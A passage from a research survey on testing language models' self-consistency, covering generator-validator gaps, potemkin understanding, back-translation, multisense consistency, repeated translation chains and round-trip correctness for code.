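Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-5.4. For basketball games from around 2013, it gave the correct final score about 50% of the time, accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected an altered score 88% of the time. If it rejected its own wrong scores at the same rate, it would accept 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 46% of its answers. This low self-agreement would come from a fairly good validator checking an unreliable generator. The words and numbers would mean the same thing in both roles, so the mismatch wouldn't be evidence of a private convention.

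### Can agreement replace an answer key?

People who check AI output often have no correct answers to compare it with, so they are tempted to rely on agreement. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) measured how many errors this misses. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in several wordings and checked whether the answers stayed the same. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% were highly consistent across the wordings, and in most of these cases the model gave the identical wrong answer every time. The study compared repeated answers without using a validator, but relying on a validator's agreement raises the same problem.

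Inconsistent answers were still more likely to be wrong. By their counts, about 34% of them were wrong, compared with 6% of the consistent ones. Keeping only consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. An overseer could check the inconsistent answers first, but most of the errors would be among the consistent ones.

Having a model check its own work can even lower accuracy. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small open models solve each mathematics or science problem four times. When the answers differed, a checker looked for one with sound reasoning. Accuracy was 3.5 to 5.9 points higher than with a majority vote when the checker was a stronger model, but 2.2 to 3.3 points lower when the small models checked their own solutions under the same instructions. The small models judged their own reasoning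 sound about ten times as often as the stronger checker did.

Repeating the check helps only with random errors. Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation*, had two open models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, score their own solutions again and again. If a model ranks a particular wrong solution above a right one with probability p, that error splits into two parts:

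p = p² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the systematic error, and the second is how much the ranking varies between attempts. With more computation, the rankings became steadier, but some wrong solutions still ranked above right ones. Buvanesh and colleagues estimate that systematic error would eventually account for 91% to 99% of the remaining error.

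## Can a model produce what it does not understand?

A model that rejects its own answer may seem never to have understood it. Two papers make a more general argument from this idea. West, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Generative AI Paradox* that models can write and draw things they don't understand. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that models can define a concept correctly without understanding it. Both arguments depend on a comparison with people, much of which the researchers assumed instead of measuring.

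### The generative AI paradox

For most people, writing a good short story is much harder than answering simple questions about one. West and colleagues suggest that generative models differ, because training rewards them for reproducing expert-like output and rewards understanding only where it helps with that. Let g be how well someone generates answers to a task t, and u how well they understand such answers. The hypothesis is

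g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

The hypothesis is that a person who writes as well as the model would understand the task noticeably better than the model does. The paper sets no value for ε, the smallest gap that counts. Suppose a person and a model both write acceptable replies 90% of the time, but the person picks the right reply from a list 95% of the time and the model only 80%. That 15-point gap would support the hypothesis. The hypothesis can hold even if the model chooses as well as it writes, as long as a person with the same writing ability chooses noticeably better. The claim therefore has no meaning without a human baseline.

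In the first of two tests, a model writes an answer to a task and separately picks the right answer to the same task from a list. West and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 datasets covering dialogue, reading, summaries, common sense and inference. On 10 of them, at least one model was better than people at writing answers but worse at choosing them, and on 7 this was true of both models. However, the human results combined people who had written the datasets' reference answers with crowd workers who had passed a qualification round, so the study never compared a person's choices with the same person's writing.

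The gap grew when the wrong options were subtle. On news summaries, GPT-4 chose correctly 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were about something else, but only 19% of the time when they contained small factual changes. GPT-4 had written the subtly wrong summaries from altered documents, while people had written the correct ones. The crowd workers often preferred GPT-4's style to that of human writers. If GPT-4 had the same preference, style alone would have biased it towards the wrong answer.

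In the second test, a model answers questions about its own output. For example, it writes an article from a summary and then has to pick the best summary of that article. West and colleagues used only outputs that people had approved, so a model couldn't lose points for catching a real mistake. Both models still made frequent errors, and people answering the same questions did better. The researchers assumed that people would understand their own writing with near-perfect accuracy.

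Some of the paper's hand-made examples show that results can depend heavily on grading. GPT-4 wrote a story about three friends who build a house. Two of them put up the framework, walls and roof, and the third handles the plumbing. When asked about the order, GPT-4 answered that the story suggests the plumbing came after the walls and roof. The researchers marked this as an error because plumbing normally goes in before the walls, but the answer is a fair reading of the story.

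In the image tests, the image generator Midjourney satisfied between 63% and 85% of the prompts, depending on the dataset. Image-reading models had to choose which of two pictures matched a caption. The best of them were right 85% to 88% of the time, compared with 93% to 100% for people. These figures fit the paradox only if ordinary people would draw worse than Midjourney, which they probably would. But because different models did the drawing and the judging, the result cannot show that a model fails to understand its own pictures.

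### Gaps in the opposite direction

An appendix to *The Generative AI Paradox* describes a task where the usual gap between generation and understanding reversed. GPT-4 had to write under strict rules, such as a ten-word sentence whose third, seventh and tenth words are "soft", "beach" and "math". It was often better at judging whether its attempt followed the rules than at following them. West and colleagues suggest that precise rules make text hard to write but easy to check.

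Newer models show a similar pattern. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested models on judging single candidate answers and on listing every acceptable answer to a question. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 and a Claude Opus model scored 0.93 to 0.96 at judging on one type of question, but 0.26 and 0.08 lower, respectively, at listing. Both also had a large gap between judging and listing on code. Some models that can both read and draw images are also better at reading them.

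Whether a model is weaker at generating or at understanding therefore seems to depend on the task. In open-ended writing, a model can stick to what it does well, while a question about the result can concern any detail. When the writing must follow strict rules, the model loses that freedom. These results don't fit a general law that models generate better than they understand.

### Potemkin understanding

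The best-known example from Mancoridis and colleagues also runs against the paradox. GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when completing a poem in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked, it correctly said that the two words don't rhyme, so it judged better than it wrote. Mancoridis and colleagues call this kind of failure a potemkin, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

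Their formal definition starts from a concept such as the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables. Let X be the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation is a function

f: X → {0, 1}

that gives 1 to every text it treats as valid and 0 to the rest. The correct interpretation is f\*. Someone who believes that the middle line has eight syllables has a different f, which accepts some false haikus and rejects all the real ones.

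Exams work on people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Let f\* be the correct interpretation of a concept, and F the set of interpretations a person might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts that exposes every human misunderstanding, so if f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f matches f\* on everything in S but f ≠ f\*. Each text on which they differ is a potemkin. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, passing a human exam doesn't prove that they understand it.

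A private convention would fit this definition well, since a model could define a word as people do and still apply it by a different rule. But f assigns each text a single fixed verdict, and GPT-4o was inconsistent about whether "soft" was a valid rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues therefore measured both how often models misapply a concept and how often they contradict themselves about it.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" first tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. It covered seven models and 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write new ones under extra constraints, and edit texts so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on concepts that the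 model had defined correctly. It was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for writing and editing.

The researchers doubled the classification error rate so that guessing between two options would score 1. The actual rate was 27.5%. They didn't double the writing and editing rates, so models did fail 40% of those tasks.

The second measurement, the incoherence test, is a round trip. Each of nine models wrote five instances and five non-instances of every concept, then judged in a separate query whether each text was an instance. The design closely resembles Li and colleagues' test of generator-validator consistency, including the safeguard against a model that always answers "yes". The incoherence score is again twice the disagreement rate, so GPT-4o's 0.64 means it contradicted itself 32% of the time. The table converts all the doubled scores to disagreement rates, shown as percentages.

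| Model | Classified wrongly | Wrote a wrong example | Edited wrongly | Contradicted its own example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 28.5% | 43% | 36% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
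| o1-mini | – | – | – | 8% |
| o3-mini | – | – | – | 1.5% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% | 11% |

Models that contradicted themselves less were not better at applying concepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest mistakes in writing and editing but contradicted itself on 30.5% of its own examples, and on about half of those from game theory. Qwen2-VL rarely contradicted itself and was the worst at classifying and writing. A model could choose easy examples when it was tested for self-contradiction, but in the other tasks it had to work with what the researchers had prepared.

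If a model used a concept with its own consistent meaning, it would show low incoherence and many errors by human standards, as DeepSeek-R1 does. But overly hard tasks or disputable labels would produce the same pattern.

### Were the tasks fair?

Failure rates varied widely between subjects. On average, the seven models failed about 71% of the writing tasks in game theory, 40% in literary techniques and 16% in psychological biases. A typical game theory task was to build a 3×3 table of payoffs with a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes and no number appearing twice. (An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.) A student who understood the concept could easily fail this on a first try. Each model wrote only one example per concept, so its game theory score is based on at most nine answers.

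Models had the most trouble classifying psychological biases, where they disagreed with the reference labels about 35% of the time. The examples came from Reddit posts by people asking whether they were overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. DeepSeek-R1 misclassified 41% of the bias examples but only 9% of those from game theory, where the definition settles the answer. Some of its errors on the bias examples may be differences of opinion about whether a post shows the bias.

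The first objection Mancoridis and colleagues answer is that one correct definition is too weak a keystone, since a teacher would also want to see a student use the concept. They simulated stricter keystones that also required several correct classifications, and found that performance on further questions improved only modestly. But their standard for success was demanding, because a model counted as understanding a concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. A model that is right 90% of the time would do that in only about 35% of cases (0.9¹⁰).

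The second objection is that people might fail these tasks too. The researchers reply with selected examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept wouldn't make. The examples show that models make strange mistakes, but not how often people would fail the same tasks after giving a correct definition.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues this point further, noting that students memorize definitions they can't apply and that people also use concepts they can't define. The critic still doubts that people would fail 20% to 30% of the time, and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalize poorly. The 20% to 30% range is too low for writing and editing, because the critic halved all three potemkin rates when only the classification rate had been doubled.

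### Do reasoning models close the gap?

The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have the lowest incoherence scores (0.03 and 0.04). The closest comparison is between R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which share a base model. R1 contradicted itself 2% of the time, compared with 6.5% for V3. A likely reason is that a reasoning model can do part of the round trip before giving its answer, for example by drafting a line, noticing that it doesn't rhyme and replacing it.

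GPT-4o's striking contradictions were not a permanent feature of language models. Less than a year later, OpenAI released o3-mini, a reasoning model with a low score. Models can also score low without reasoning. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 4.5%, lower than the 8% of o1-mini, which does reason.

Reasoning made less difference in another automated test by Mancoridis and colleagues. A model that had answered an exam question correctly wrote five related questions, answered them and then graded its own answers. It also graded versions of those answers in which it had inserted a subtle error. Overall, 31% of the grades were wrong. The rate was 33% for o3-mini and 25% for R1, compared with 19% for V3. The LessWrong critic noticed that the reasoning models had higher error rates but had no explanation. The grading prompt allowed a pass only if the answer and its reasoning were completely correct, so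 reasoning models may have been stricter graders. Separating wrongly rejected answers from missed errors would help to check this, but the paper doesn't do so.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on potemkins. They argue that every rejected answer reveals a misunderstanding, either in the answer or in the grade, and that a model will also miss some of its errors. Their own example shows a weakness in this argument. Claude wrote a question about two people, where one's father and the other's mother had grandfathers who were brothers. It correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, but then rejected that answer. The parents are second cousins, which makes their children third cousins. Claude may have misunderstood cousinhood when grading, or it may only have miscounted a generation, but the test counts either mistake as a failure to understand the concept.

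Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Potemkin benchmark on the strongest models of late 2026. Studies of related gaps suggest that those gaps have narrowed but not disappeared. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, letting a model reason closed the gap between judging and listing when the model could follow an explicit rule. *CORE* (2025) found that models that failed a mathematics exercise could usually recite the definition of the concept involved, such as linear independence.

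*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 checks proofs inconsistently. One rule of logic takes "A or B" and "not A" and concludes B. GPT-5.2 sometimes rejected a use of this rule because the second statement wasn't literally one of the two options with "not" in front of it. On another problem, it accepted the rule's use on "not A or not C" and "C", although its strict reading would have required "not not C". Either standard would be defensible if applied consistently.

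### Can a failure prove a lack of understanding?

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance on a particular occasion. A nervous student can fail an exam on a subject she knows. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf argue that people forget this when they test models. They call the assumption that a failed test always means a missing ability "auxiliary oversight". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a base model, which has had no training in following instructions. It may be unable to answer a question in the required format and still assign the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

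In early tests, GPT-3.5 could predict that someone would be misled by a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". In a well-known failure from 2023, it still expected the person to be misled when the bag was transparent, which seemed to show that it had no real grasp of beliefs. But Keller and Eisenmann (2026) report in *Understanding Large Language Models* that many such errors came from missing a fact about bags, since later researchers found that they disappeared when the prompt spelled out that a person can see into a transparent bag.

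Help in the prompt also reduces some failures. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models answer direct questions about a character's mental state with how well they apply that knowledge. The gap varied by model and task, and worked examples in the prompt partly closed it. A few examples are unlikely to teach a model a concept it lacks, though they may reveal a pattern in the expected answers.

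Looking inside a model can provide stronger evidence. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a small model that other researchers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. Those researchers concluded that it had not recovered the true map, because it sometimes made turns that implied impossible streets. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map in its activations. The errors came from a different mechanism that located the taxi on the map and became unreliable on long trips and detours. In another case, models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Amplifying the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

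Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a model's abilities to explain, apply and check a concept may rely on separate mechanisms. In people these abilities usually go together, so a person's good explanation is evidence of wider understanding. They think GPT-4o's failed poem shows partial understanding, because the model could still explain the rhyme scheme and spot the error. But they concede that behaviour alone can't show whether GPT-4o lacked the right mechanism for writing the poem or had one that other mechanisms overrode. Nobody has traced that failure inside GPT-4o, so neither their reading nor the claim that the understanding was an illusion has been proven.

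Correct answers don't prove that a model understands. Queloz and Beckmann cite a model that reliably classified film reviews, but often did so by using the actors' names. Replacing a name with that of an actor whose films usually got the opposite kind of review often reversed the model's classification.

The practical warning from Mancoridis and colleagues still holds despite these objections. A correct definition is weak evidence that a model will apply the concept correctly, so anyone relying on a model to apply a concept has to test it on applications. GPT-4o's poem is also poor evidence that the model has a private meaning of "rhyme". The model defined the rhyme scheme as people do and rejected "soft" for the same reason they would, so it failed to apply the ordinary meaning while writing.

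## What survives when a model translates or rewords a text and works from the result?

Defining a rhyme scheme and writing a poem in it are different tasks, so a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. Tests that use translation or paraphrase avoid this difference because the text should keep its meaning. A tester can translate the text back into the original language and compare it with the original, or have the model do the same task with the original and the changed version and compare the answers.

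### Two uses of back-translation

Developers use back-translation to make training data. A translation system learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, and most languages have few such pairs. For example, a developer who wants an English-to-Finnish system may have plenty of Finnish text but few translations of it. An existing system translates the Finnish into English, and the developer trains the new system with the machine's English as the input and the original Finnish as the desired output. The English may be clumsy, but the new system learns its Finnish from text that people wrote. This became common practice after Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch described it for neural networks in 2016.

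The other use is much older. Richard Brislin proposed back-translation in 1970 as a way to check translations for cross-cultural research. Someone who can't read Finnish and has no reference translation can still check a Finnish translation by having it translated back into English and comparing the result with the English original.

### How a bad translation comes back intact

The standard objection to this check is that the return step can repair or hide an error, as happened with Somers's "tit for tat". An example sentence from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of how well models handle 30 languages, shows how this could happen: "It's raining cats and dogs, so the game is off." Here are two ways it could be translated into German and back.

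| German | Is the German right? | Back in English |
|---|---|---|
| Es regnet Katzen und Hunde, also fällt das Spiel aus. | No, German has no such idiom | It's raining cats and dogs, so the game is off. |
| Es regnet in Strömen, also fällt das Spiel aus. | Yes | It's pouring, so the game is off. |

Scoring by matching words gives the bad translation full marks and the good one a lower score. Comparing meanings would raise the good translation's score, but the bad one would still get full marks because its back-translation is identical to the original English. Comparing the two English sentences can't show how a German reader would understand the German one.

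Errors can disappear in other ways too. Crone, Power and Weldon (2020), in *Quality Estimation Using Round-Trip Translation with Sentence Embeddings*, found that a translation system sometimes copied an English sentence instead of translating it, mostly when the sentence consisted of names and titles. There was then nothing to translate back, so the round trip got a perfect score. Grammatical mistakes can also disappear. The Finnish sentence "Meidän piti mennä Thaimaaseen" has the wrong ending on the word for Thailand, but it would still be translated back as "We were supposed to go to Thailand". Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, suspected that some return systems restore missing words. If the outward step shortens "Kim Jong Un" to "Kim", a return system trained on news may restore the full name.

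### Comparing meanings instead of words

Early researchers mostly scored round trips with BLEU, which counts the short runs of words that two texts share. They found that the scores were a poor guide to translation quality, but this was partly because BLEU gives low scores to rewordings that keep the meaning. In an example from Moon and colleagues, "We know it won't change students' behaviour instantly" came back as "We know that it will not change student behavior immediately" and ranked 1,947th out of 1,997 round trips by BLEU score.

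Moon and colleagues instead used language models to turn words and sentences into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors even if they share few words. They tested this on 22 English-to-German systems that people had already rated, using Google Translate to translate the output back into English. The correlation between a system's round-trip score and its human rating was 0.80 with BLEU and 0.95 with BERTScore, which compares word vectors. Comparing meanings also made the choice of back-translation system matter less. With the weakest one, the correlation fell to 0.51 for BLEU but was still 0.91 for a measure based on sentence vectors.

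German was one of the best cases. Across eight languages, BERTScore's correlation for translations out of English averaged 0.65, but for Chinese it was only 0.07. In most languages, the correlation also fell towards zero or below when the comparison covered only the best systems.

Single sentences are much harder to judge than whole systems, because a system's score averages over many sentences and so evens out round trips that come back well by luck. Crone and colleagues translated about 7,000 German translations back into English and compared the results with human ratings of the German. Scores based on word matching had a correlation of 0.05 to 0.08 with the ratings, and scores based on sentence vectors had 0.07 to 0.11. For Chinese the correlation was 0.25, slightly higher than the 0.19 for a standard method.

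Some of the human ratings were odd, which would lower any correlation. Raters gave an average of 87 out of 100 to a German sentence saying little more than that Wakan Tanka is a Wakan Tanka, but 12.7 to a reasonable translation about a wrestling title. Even so, a round trip seems more useful to a developer ranking translation systems than to a user checking whether one sentence is right.

### Round trips with recent models

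Burkert and colleagues had 53 large language models each translate 100 English sentences into 29 other languages and back, using a separate request for each direction. Three small models then scored how much of the meaning had survived. On a sample of 300 round trips, their average score correlated at 0.78 with that of three professional linguists. The linguists also compared the original English with the final English, so their agreement with the models doesn't show that the translations in between were good.

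Strong models now avoid many of the failures that researchers documented in 2024 and 2025. Numbers, dates, idioms and counterfactuals nearly always came back intact, though some idioms may have survived only because the model translated them word for word. Round trips failed most reliably when the text described two people of the same gender, so that only the context showed whom each pronoun referred to. The result usually kept the events but lost who did what. For example, "she dismissed his concerns" came back as "the concerns were dismissed". This happened in both widely used and rare languages.

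In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) used a longer round trip, with each of 200 English texts passing through four languages before returning to English. A judge model deducted points for errors, and a score of at least 80 counted as a pass. The table shows the share of trips that passed, grouped by how much text exists in the languages involved.

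| Model | Well-resourced languages | Medium | Includes low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.0% | 94.7% | 59.2% |
| GLM-5, with reasoning | 89.8% | 80.0% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 89.0% | 81.3% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 81.3% | 57.7% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 67.7% | 46.5% | 0.2% |

The last column combines an African and a South American chain. Gemini passed only 40% of the time on the South American one, which runs through Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish and Guarani.

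Skorobogat and colleagues conclude that reasoning often hurts translation, but the reasoning version had the better overall average in five of the seven pairs they tested. Burkert and colleagues found that reasoning reliably helped.

Skorobogat and colleagues also report that scores from simpler round trips had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote on models' answers. The comparison covered only six versions of three models. With six items, a rank correlation of 0.94 means that the two rankings differ by one swap of neighbours. Only six of the 720 possible orders would match at least this well, so the result probably isn't luck, but the sample is too small to support a general claim on its own.

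They argue that modern models have largely overcome the old objection. They sent 60 sentences full of idioms, ambiguous words and other classic translation problems through the same chains, and the models ranked in much the same order as before. They also noticed that strong models tended to reproduce an awkward intermediate phrase faithfully instead of correcting it. This makes a repair like "Kim" to "Kim Jong Un" less likely, but it doesn't help with "Katzen und Hunde", where a faithful return hides the error.

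### One task in two wordings

Translating back into English tests the intermediate text only indirectly. Multisense consistency tests that text by having the model work from it. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes introduced the method in *Separating form and meaning* (2023) and extended it in *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024).

Ohmer and colleagues took the idea from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, who asked why "the morning star is the evening star" is informative when "the morning star is the morning star" is not. Both names refer to the planet Venus. Frege answered that the names have the same reference, the thing they pick out, but different senses, the ways they present it. Someone who knows that both names refer to Venus should give the same answer to a factual question about it, whichever name appears in the question. Ohmer and colleagues use "sense" more loosely, to cover any translation or paraphrase.

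The test has four steps:

1. The model answers each question xᵢ, giving the answer rᵢ.
2. The model translates or paraphrases the question, giving xᵢ\*.
3. The model answers xᵢ\* in a separate request, giving rᵢ\*.
4. The tester computes the share of questions on which the two answers agree.

The score is

C = (1/n) × Σ f(rᵢ, rᵢ\*)

where n is the number of questions and f is 1 if the answers mean the same and 0 if they don't. Wrong answers can still match, as when a model names Marrakesh as Morocco's capital in English and "Marrakesch" in German.

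The model has to write the second version itself because the test concerns what the model treats as equivalent. A person who doesn't know that the evening star is the morning star can give different answers about the two without contradicting themselves. Likewise, a model could answer a question and someone else's translation of it differently because it interpreted them as different questions. That explanation is less plausible when the model wrote the translation as an equivalent of the original. The method also needs no human translators, and the new versions can't have leaked into the training data.

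The 2023 study tested a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 in English, German and Chinese. In PAWS-X, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and many of the pairs differ only in word order. In XNLI, it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The table gives the share of matching answers when the model translated the whole task, only the instruction or only the sentences.

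| Task and translation | Whole task | Instruction only | Sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS-X, English to German | 84% | 93% | 85% |
| PAWS-X, English to Chinese | 76% | 91% | 79% |
| PAWS-X, German to English | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| PAWS-X, Chinese to English | 70% | 87% | 75% |
| XNLI, English to German | 74% | 81% | 76% |
| XNLI, English to Chinese | 67% | 77% | 71% |
| XNLI, German to English | 63% | 69% | 81% |
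| XNLI, Chinese to English | 67% | 79% | 72% |

These scores are less impressive than they look, since correct answers agree even if the model works them out separately. If a model is right 85% of the time in each language on a yes-or-no task, and its errors are unrelated, its answers will match in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases.

The 2024 study used a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. It added paraphrases in English and translations into Italian, Dutch and Swedish, dropped Chinese and included simple factual questions. It also measured how often the model's answers matched when it was given the same English question twice. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, they matched 88.9% of the time, compared with 61.5% when the second question was a paraphrase. In one case the model named Brigitte Oertli in answer to the original question and Karin Dedler in answer to the paraphrase.

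### Was the translation at fault?

A low score could simply mean that the model translates badly. In the 2023 study, GPT-3.5 translated the Chinese instruction for XNLI into English using "covers" where the original meant "entails", which may explain some of the mismatches. The 2024 study therefore includes several checks on translation quality.

Native speakers found the translated instructions largely correct. Ohmer and colleagues scored the translated sentences with COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. The correlation between COMET scores and consistency was between −0.06 and 0.21, and keeping only the best translations changed consistency by less than three percentage points. But COMET may miss small errors that matter, especially on a task where swapping two names reverses the answer.

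They also replaced the model's translations of the sentences with reference translations from existing datasets. Consistency fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 points, whereas it should have risen if bad translations had caused the mismatches. A private convention could explain the drop, because a model would understand its own odd German better than anyone else's. But native speakers had noticed that the model's translated instructions stayed close to the English wording. If its translated sentences did too, the model may have had fewer reasons to change its answer.

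On XNLI, translating only the instruction into German changed the model's answers more often than translating only the sentences. Answers matched 57.9% of the time with a German instruction and the original English sentences, and 88.5% with an English instruction and German sentences, so the model had more trouble understanding the task than the sentences. The pattern reversed on a reading comprehension task with a simpler instruction, where answers matched 94.1% of the time when only the instruction was in German and 84.7% when only the text was.

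Matching wrong answers are better evidence of a shared understanding than matching correct ones, because a model could learn a correct fact separately from English and German texts but is less likely to learn the same mistake from both. GPT-3.5's answers matched less often across languages when its English answer was wrong, and the drop was larger than the drop when it answered the same English question twice.

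The model also usually did better on questions about writers and companies when the question was in the language of the relevant country. On Dutch writers, for example, it was almost four points more accurate in Dutch than its average across the languages. This suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned some facts in one language without being able to use them fully in another. The model can understand a question as a Dutch reader would and still fail to recall the answer, so the gap can be explained without supposing that it gives words a private meaning. Both studies cover only GPT-3.5, so we can infer little about current models from their percentages.

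### A hundred trips in a row

Small losses can add up when a model's output becomes its next input, as when it repeatedly edits a document or converts between text and images. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times.

One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama sent it through Thai:

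| Round trips | What the English text said |
|---|---|
| 2 | A stone slab fell off the lorry and caused up to £50,000 of damage |
| 10 | A bus received a $50,000 fine after a large rock came loose from it |
| 50 | A bus received $50,000 in compensation after a rock struck it |
| 100 | A small car received $50,000 in compensation after an accident and an explosion |

The number survived, but it changed from the value of a car into a fine and then into compensation.

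To measure the loss of facts, Mohamed and colleagues split each returned text into individual claims and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check them against the original. On news articles, both models lost accuracy roughly five times as fast through Thai as through French. German and Dutch did about as well as French, while Chinese and Vietnamese fell in between.

More complicated chains did worse. In one, each loop passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with Llama or Mistral picked at random for each translation. After ten loops, 5.4% of the claims in the text agreed with the original, and after 100 loops, 4% did. In a chain with only French and Thai, 6.3% agreed after ten loops. The number of translations could explain the difference, because a loop through four languages takes five translations and a loop through two takes three.

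Sampling temperature had a large effect. In French chains with Llama at a temperature near zero, accuracy dropped slightly in the first two trips and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it kept falling. A likely reason is that a nearly deterministic model soon reaches a text that comes back unchanged, so every later trip returns the same text. With random sampling, each trip is another chance to lose a fact. If a fact has a 99% chance of surviving each trip, and the trips are independent, its chance of surviving 100 trips is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

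Llama also preserved more when instructed not to add, omit or modify any details than when simply asked to translate.

These results come from models with seven to nine billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Gemini 3 Flash's 97% pass rate over five translations suggests that newer models lose much less in widely used languages, but five translations are far fewer than 200.

The chains also offer a rough test for private conventions, meaning signals in a model's text that only the same model can interpret. If the text carried such signals, passing it to a different model should do extra damage. Combining Llama and Mistral was slightly worse than using either alone for French, and also for rephrasing English articles without translating them. For Thai, the combination did better than Mistral alone and worse than Llama alone, as a simple difference in skill would predict.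 The extra damage also has an ordinary explanation, which is that one model may settle on wording that it then leaves alone, while a second model keeps changing it. In the lorry story, at least, nothing was hidden from human readers, who could compare the tenth version with the original and see that the lorry had become a bus.

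## What do round trips through code and documents reveal?

Scoring a news story after a hundred round trips through Thai requires someone to decide which of its claims still agree with the original. Scoring code requires much less judgment, because a computer can run two different-looking programs on the same inputs to check whether they do the same thing. The computer also doesn't share the model's habits. A model can be wrong about what a Python command does, but it can't give the command a private meaning, because the program will still run by Python's rules.

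### From code to English and back

Programmers often test compression software by compressing a file, decompressing it and checking that the original comes back. Allamanis and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in 2024. Their test, round-trip correctness, has five steps:

1. The tester picks a few lines of a program that comes with unit tests, which are short checks that the code gives the expected results.
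2. The model describes those lines in English, in at most 128 characters.
3. The tester deletes the lines and puts the description in their place as a comment.
4. The model sees the comment and the surrounding code, and writes new lines.
5. The tester runs the unit tests.

With n descriptions of the code x and m attempts to write code from each, the score is

RTC(x) = 1 / (n × m) × Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(x, x̂ᵢⱼ)

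where x̂ᵢⱼ is the model's j-th attempt from the i-th description, and sim is 1 if the attempt passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. In most of the experiments, n was 3 and m was 1.

One example comes from more-itertools, a Python library. A function goes through a list and skips any item it has seen recently. It keeps the last n items in a "window", along with a count of each. The lines under test run only when the window is full, and they lower the count of the oldest item. Gemini Pro described them in three ways:

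| Description, in outline | New code | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first item in the window and lower its count | Did this even when the window wasn't full | Failed |
| If the window is full, discard the oldest item and update the counts | Removed the oldest item and lowered its count | Passed |
| A wrong formula for choosing an item | Copied the formula | Failed |

One success in three attempts gives a score of 1/3. The new code followed its description reasonably well each time, so the failures came from the descriptions. The first description left out the condition about the full window, and a human programmer working from it would probably have made the same mistake. The success was partly luck. The original code only looked up the oldest item, but the word "discard" led the model to remove it. This made no difference because a full window drops its oldest item when a new one arrives.

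### Did the description help?

The surrounding code may reveal what the missing lines should do, so the forward lift measures only the improvement over an empty comment. Allamanis and colleagues measured it on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They removed the human-written descriptions and had seven models write their own. The last column shows how often each model solved the problems from the human descriptions.

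| Model | Empty comment | Own description (round trip) | Forward lift (points) | Human description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 9.8% | 40.2% | 30.4 | 75.6% |
| Gemini 1 Pro | 15.2% | 34.8% | 19.6 | 63.4% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 11.0% | 31.7% | 20.7 | 46.3% |
| Gemini Nano 2 | 15.2% | 18.9% | 3.7 | 33.4% |
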